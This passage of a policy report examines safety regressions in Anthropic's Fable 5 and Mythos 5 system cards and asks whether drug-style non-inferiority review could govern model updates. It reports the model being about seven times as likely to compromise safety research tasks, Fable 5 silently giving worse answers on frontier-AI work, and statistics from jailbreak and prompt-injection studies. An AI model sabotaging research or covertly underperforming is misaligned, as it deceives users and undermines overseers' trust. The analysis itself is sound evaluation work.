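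The fix doesn't cover products that other companies build on Claude unless those companies add comparable protections, as Anthropic encourages them to do. A person who talks to a companion app can't tell whether its developer has added them. They may not know that the app uses Claude, in which case they wouldn't know which system card to read.

### Regressions under a reassuring headline

The centre for AI security and safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reviewed the documents but didn't test the models. It concluded that Anthropic had reported several safety regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

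One of its examples is the decline on self-harm, where the criticism is only partly fair. Anthropic opens the card's summary reassuringly but admits the regressions in the same paragraph, adding that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with them. Readers did notice the admission, and one on the forum Hacker News quoted Anthropic's sentence about suicide and self-harm, amazed that someone had decided the regression was acceptable.

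Still, the summary doesn't give the size of the drop, and the 54% figure doesn't appear until page 79. "Largely dealt with" also overstates how far the problem is solved for a company that uses the model without the claude.ai prompt.

Another example is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula has a stronger case here, because Anthropic's summary describes the model's overall behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, and doesn't mention the institute's result. The test concerns the model's own misconduct, not its willingness to help a user cause harm, but someone deciding whether to trust it with research would want to know the result.

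Simula also said that the model had become worse at resisting prompt injection, in which text from a website or document contains instructions meant to hijack the model. Whether it had regressed depends on the test and the older model used for comparison. Anthropic reported results between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer use, and the best result so far on an outside test by the security company Gray Swan.

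Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and argued that the problem affects the whole industry. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compare with others. Critics can find more regressions when a developer publishes more results, so a card with few regressions may simply reflect less testing.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

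At launch, on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 also gave worse answers, with no notice to the user, when its filters detected work on developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic added these filters because it was worried about speeding up other companies that build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. When the filters for cybersecurity or biology stopped a request, by contrast, the apps notified users that another model had answered.

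Anthropic disclosed the hidden limits in the system card, but a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the limits had caused it. The limits affected only 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong. The review argued that the damage to trust was much wider. If people start to wonder whether the model is sabotaging them on 3% of queries, they are suspicious of a hundred times as many queries as the limits affect. Researchers could also no longer assume that a strange result in machine learning was just a mistake, as it often is.

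Anthropic apologised and changed the limits within two days. In the revised card of 11 June, Anthropic says that the filters now send such requests to an Opus model, and that the apps show the user which model it is. Those users still do not get Fable 5's best work, but they can see when this happens and use another tool.

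## Would drug-style benefit-risk review work for language models?

Much of drug-style review would work for language models. Before testing a new model, a developer can decide how much harmlessness it is willing to lose, and the test costs far less than a drug trial. The comparison with drugs is closest when the person at risk is the user, as in conversations about self-harm. It is weakest for weapons and cyberattacks, where attackers look for requests the test missed and the victims never agreed to any risk. Current rules in the EU and the United States make developers report some changes and incidents, but they don't limit how much less harmless an update may be.

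### A margin for Fable 5.1

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 are detailed enough to try out a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that still counts as no worse. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 assisted with 2.91% of harmful requests and Fable 5.1 with 5.33%. The margins of error are 0.20 and 0.73 points, and if they are independent they combine to

√(0.20² + 0.73²) ≈ 0.76

so the loss is 2.42 points, give or take 0.76. An update passes only if the worst end of that range is below the margin.

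| | No system prompt: Mythos 5 to Fable 5.1 | claude.ai: Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests assisted, before | 2.91% | 0.46% |
| Harmful requests assisted, after | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Increase in points | 2.42 (1.66 to 3.18) | 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| Ratio | 1.83 (1.57 to 2.13) | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.28) |
| One-point margin | Fails | Passes |
| Three-point margin | Fails | Passes |
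| Five-point margin | Passes | Passes |

From a starting rate of 2.91%, a five-point margin would let harmful replies reach nearly 8%, or 2.7 times as many. The FDA's old limits for diabetes drugs capped the risk ratio instead, with a looser limit of 1.8 and a stricter one of 1.3. The update without a system prompt would fail both, while the claude.ai version would just pass the stricter one.

Anthropic doesn't define the ± in its table or caption. The calculation above treats it as a 95% interval. If it is a standard error, the range for the loss widens to between 0.9 and 3.9 points. The update would still fail the one-point margin and pass the five-point margin, though the true loss might be slightly under one point.

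Larger tests would give clearer answers. If the ± is a 95% sampling error, the tests used about 3,600 graded replies for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt and 27,000 for Mythos 5. Assuming 5% of replies are harmful, the standard formula requires about 10,000 replies from each version to give a model that is no worse than its predecessor a 90% chance of showing that its harmful rate is at most one percentage point higher. Testing all 16 policy areas separately would take 160,000 replies from each version, which is practical when another model does the grading.

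A model that fails a margin might still be worth releasing. Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on coding tests at roughly half the cost per task, and many of the replies about illegal drugs that counted against it discouraged drug use. A drug reviewer might approve a product like this with conditions, for example accepting the claude.ai version but requiring a prominent warning for companies that use the model without safety instructions.

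Someone has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a developer that already knows its model lost 2.42 points can decide that a loss of five is acceptable. Lorica (2026) raises a similar problem in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asking who would set the criteria under proposals to test models that labs use internally, and who would decide that a model is safe enough. For weapons and other severe dangers to the public, an outside body should probably set the margin, since the developer profits from the release while other people bear the risk. Developers could set their own margins for milder harms if they published them in advance.

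The margin also needs a fixed baseline. If each release may be one point worse than the last, the score could fall ten points over ten releases without any release failing.

### Whether the tests are steady enough

A one-point margin is of little use if scores vary by several points by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned versions of two small open models on 440 unsafe requests. They repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance details of training such as the order of the examples. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca or Dolly datasets always made the models more harmful, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also varied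 when they tested the same fine-tuned model repeatedly.

The nine-point gap is a serious problem for anyone who trains a model once with each of two methods and concludes that one is safer. It matters less for a release decision, because a developer ships one set of weights and can test them as often as it likes. Customers who fine-tune the model afterwards need to test their own version, even if they follow a recipe that someone else found safe.

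Two models with similar overall scores can also have different weak points. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 models with a billion parameters each, using 25 mixtures of pretraining data (the text a model learns from first), three pretraining seeds for each mixture, and two seeds for the later safety training. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The team then correlated the prompts' success rates between each pair of models, where a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

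| What differed between the two models | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| Only the seed for later training | 0.984 |
| The pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| The pretraining seed and the data | 0.779 |

The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the seed used after pretraining, but in 27% of pairs that differed in the pretraining seed. A list of jailbreaks collected from an old model's failures will therefore tend to make a newly pretrained model look safer than it is. In these experiments, the prompts that worked best on one model worked about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. If such prompts succeeded 50% of the time on the old model, they would succeed about 46.5% of the time on an equally vulnerable new model. That 3.5-point error is larger than a one-point margin, so testers need to look for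 new jailbreaks on each version as well as rerun the old ones.

A single refusal can be misleading too. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four open models that refused all 100 harmful requests when they chose the most likely token at every step. The team then estimated how likely each model was to produce something harmful if it continued in other likely ways. The estimate was 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21.1% for a Mistral model. If a request had a 0.4% chance of a harmful reply, ten independent attempts would produce at least one about 4% of the time. At 21.1%, they would do so about 91% of the time.

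The order reversed when the team applied 18 jailbreak templates and took the highest probability that any of them produced. That probability was about 91% for the Qwen models and 78% for Mistral, so Mistral was not the easiest to jailbreak, even though its refusals were the least secure under plain questioning. The usual attack success rate was 100% for all three models, so it did not show this difference. Sampling each prompt 20 times, as Chang and colleagues did, would nearly always catch a response with a 21% probability but would miss one with a 0.4% probability more than nine times in ten.

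Tests are probably consistent enough to detect a loss as large as Fable 5.1's if both versions answer the same prompts many times and the same judge grades the answers. Jailbreak tests are not precise enough to support a one-point margin.

### Where models differ from drugs

People who want to misuse a model choose their prompts to defeat its refusals, whereas patients don't choose their symptoms to defeat a drug. A harmless response rate of 99.5% offers little protection against an attacker who will try a thousand times. A reviewer can partly deal with this by setting a fixed level of attacker effort and applying the margin to what that effort achieves. Anthropic's automated attacker, for instance, gets 400 calls to the model in each session. In an outside test by Gray Swan, an attacker asked Fable 5.1 for help with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on none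 of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. Zero failures in 100 harmful questions is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, and future attackers may be more skilled, so developers have to keep testing after release.

Harm from a language model often falls on people who don't use it. A patient who risks a drug's side effects may also benefit from the drug, but a fraud victim gets nothing from the model that helped the fraudster. Many small conveniences for users should not outweigh someone else's death. The FDA already considers harm to other people when it reviews opioids. A review of language models could go further and set separate limits on severe harm to others that apply no matter how helpful the model is. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy proposal, bases its approach on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens,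 which suit such harms better than drug rules do.

Models also change much faster than drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a critical essay, says that models often come and go in 10 to 15 months, and developers update them in between. Medical devices that contain AI are a better precedent here than drugs. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It suggests testing a device's competence before sale, using an approach loosely inspired by how doctors are trained, and monitoring it afterwards based on its risk. The results before sale would become a baseline, and a maker who modified the device would retest the same abilities, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*.

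According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA's paper also covers devices built on another company's model, which that company might change without involving the device maker. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information, but device makers would still have to show that their products were safe. Companies that build on Claude or GPT are in the same position, and a similar rule would give them a reason to retest after every update.

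The FDA was only asking for comments on its plan, which depends on good monitoring. STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites a government report in which the FDA recognised that its market surveillance was inadequate and adverse events were underreported. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that the agency's device centre has in practice been reluctant to let data collected after approval make up for uncertainty before it.

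The hardest difference to overcome is that language models lack randomised trials that measure real harm. A harmless response rate only stands in for the outcome people care about, as blood sugar does in a diabetes trial. Nobody could ethically give random users a model that helps with weapons and count the attacks. But developers already compare two versions of a model on random groups of users, and to measure common harms they could count signs of distress or bad advice as well as how much people like the replies. These tests would still miss rare harms, as trials of the GLP-1 drugs missed NAION, so reviewers would have to rely on reports of harm after release.

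### Proposals for an FDA for AI

The best-known proposals for benefit-risk review would let a regulator block a model, though a regulator could require reviews without that power. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes growing support during 2023 for government scrutiny of AI before release. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style system in which companies would have to prove that a model was safe, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. He said that a drug company spends about a billion dollars convincing the FDA and that AI should face at least that requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

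Some proposals are more specific. On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent testing before anyone used or deployed dangerous systems and would ban the most dangerous ones. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies publish hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, within six months and place independent examiners inside the companies.

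Critics think approval would do more harm than good. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a drug has a specific use while a model has countless uses, most of them safe, and that delaying a leading model could do more damage than delaying a treatment. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) makes a similar point about medicines the FDA has held back. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that an AI regulator would probably punish companies the government disliked.

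The objection about uses is the strongest. The FDA judges a drug for a stated use, and a single verdict on everything a model can do would mean very little. But a reviewer could judge weapons, self-harm and fraud separately. How much delay matters depends on how long the review takes. Repeating a set of harm tests on an update needn't take long, whereas a billion-dollar approval process could take longer than the model stays in use. Cato's warning is also reasonable, given the concerns FDA staff raised about political pressure on drug reviews. Publishing the margins in advance would make favouritism easier to spot but wouldn't prevent it.

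An alternative is to copy FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry regulates brokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July 2026 that the AI industry and the administration could soon agree on a similar body for the most advanced AI. Such a body could update its tests quickly, but AI companies might have too much influence over them.

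Anthropic drafted a threshold for Congress under which a model would be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion in damage* (2026). That might be a sensible test for a ban, but a rule aimed at catastrophes could easily miss a model that gave slightly worse advice to thousands of people in crisis.

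### What current rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is binding on developers of the largest models. Anthropic says it has a compliance framework covering both. The US commitments of September 2026 are voluntary.

| Rules | When a model changes | When something goes wrong |
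|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Update the model's safety report if the case for its safety no longer holds, and generally every six months for the most capable models | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's law | Publish a new report for a substantially modified model | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
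| US commitments | Monitor models during training and deployment | Fix problems and report to a committee of the company's board |

The EU code and California's law focus on the most severe risks, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Neither would normally require a new assessment if a model became less harmless on questions about drugs or self-harm. The EU code's incident rules are broader and cover a death or serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, so a suicide after bad advice from a chatbot could count if there was evidence that the model had contributed. California's definition of a catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), so it excludes most harm to individual users.

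President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the US commitments on 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the document's four layers of control: monitoring of each model, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

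The companies set deadlines for these steps, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

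In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter standards for auditors. Another problem is that, under the commitments, auditors assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic's tests had correctly detected the fall from 97.09% to 94.67% and still have no basis for judging whether the fall was too large to release the model.
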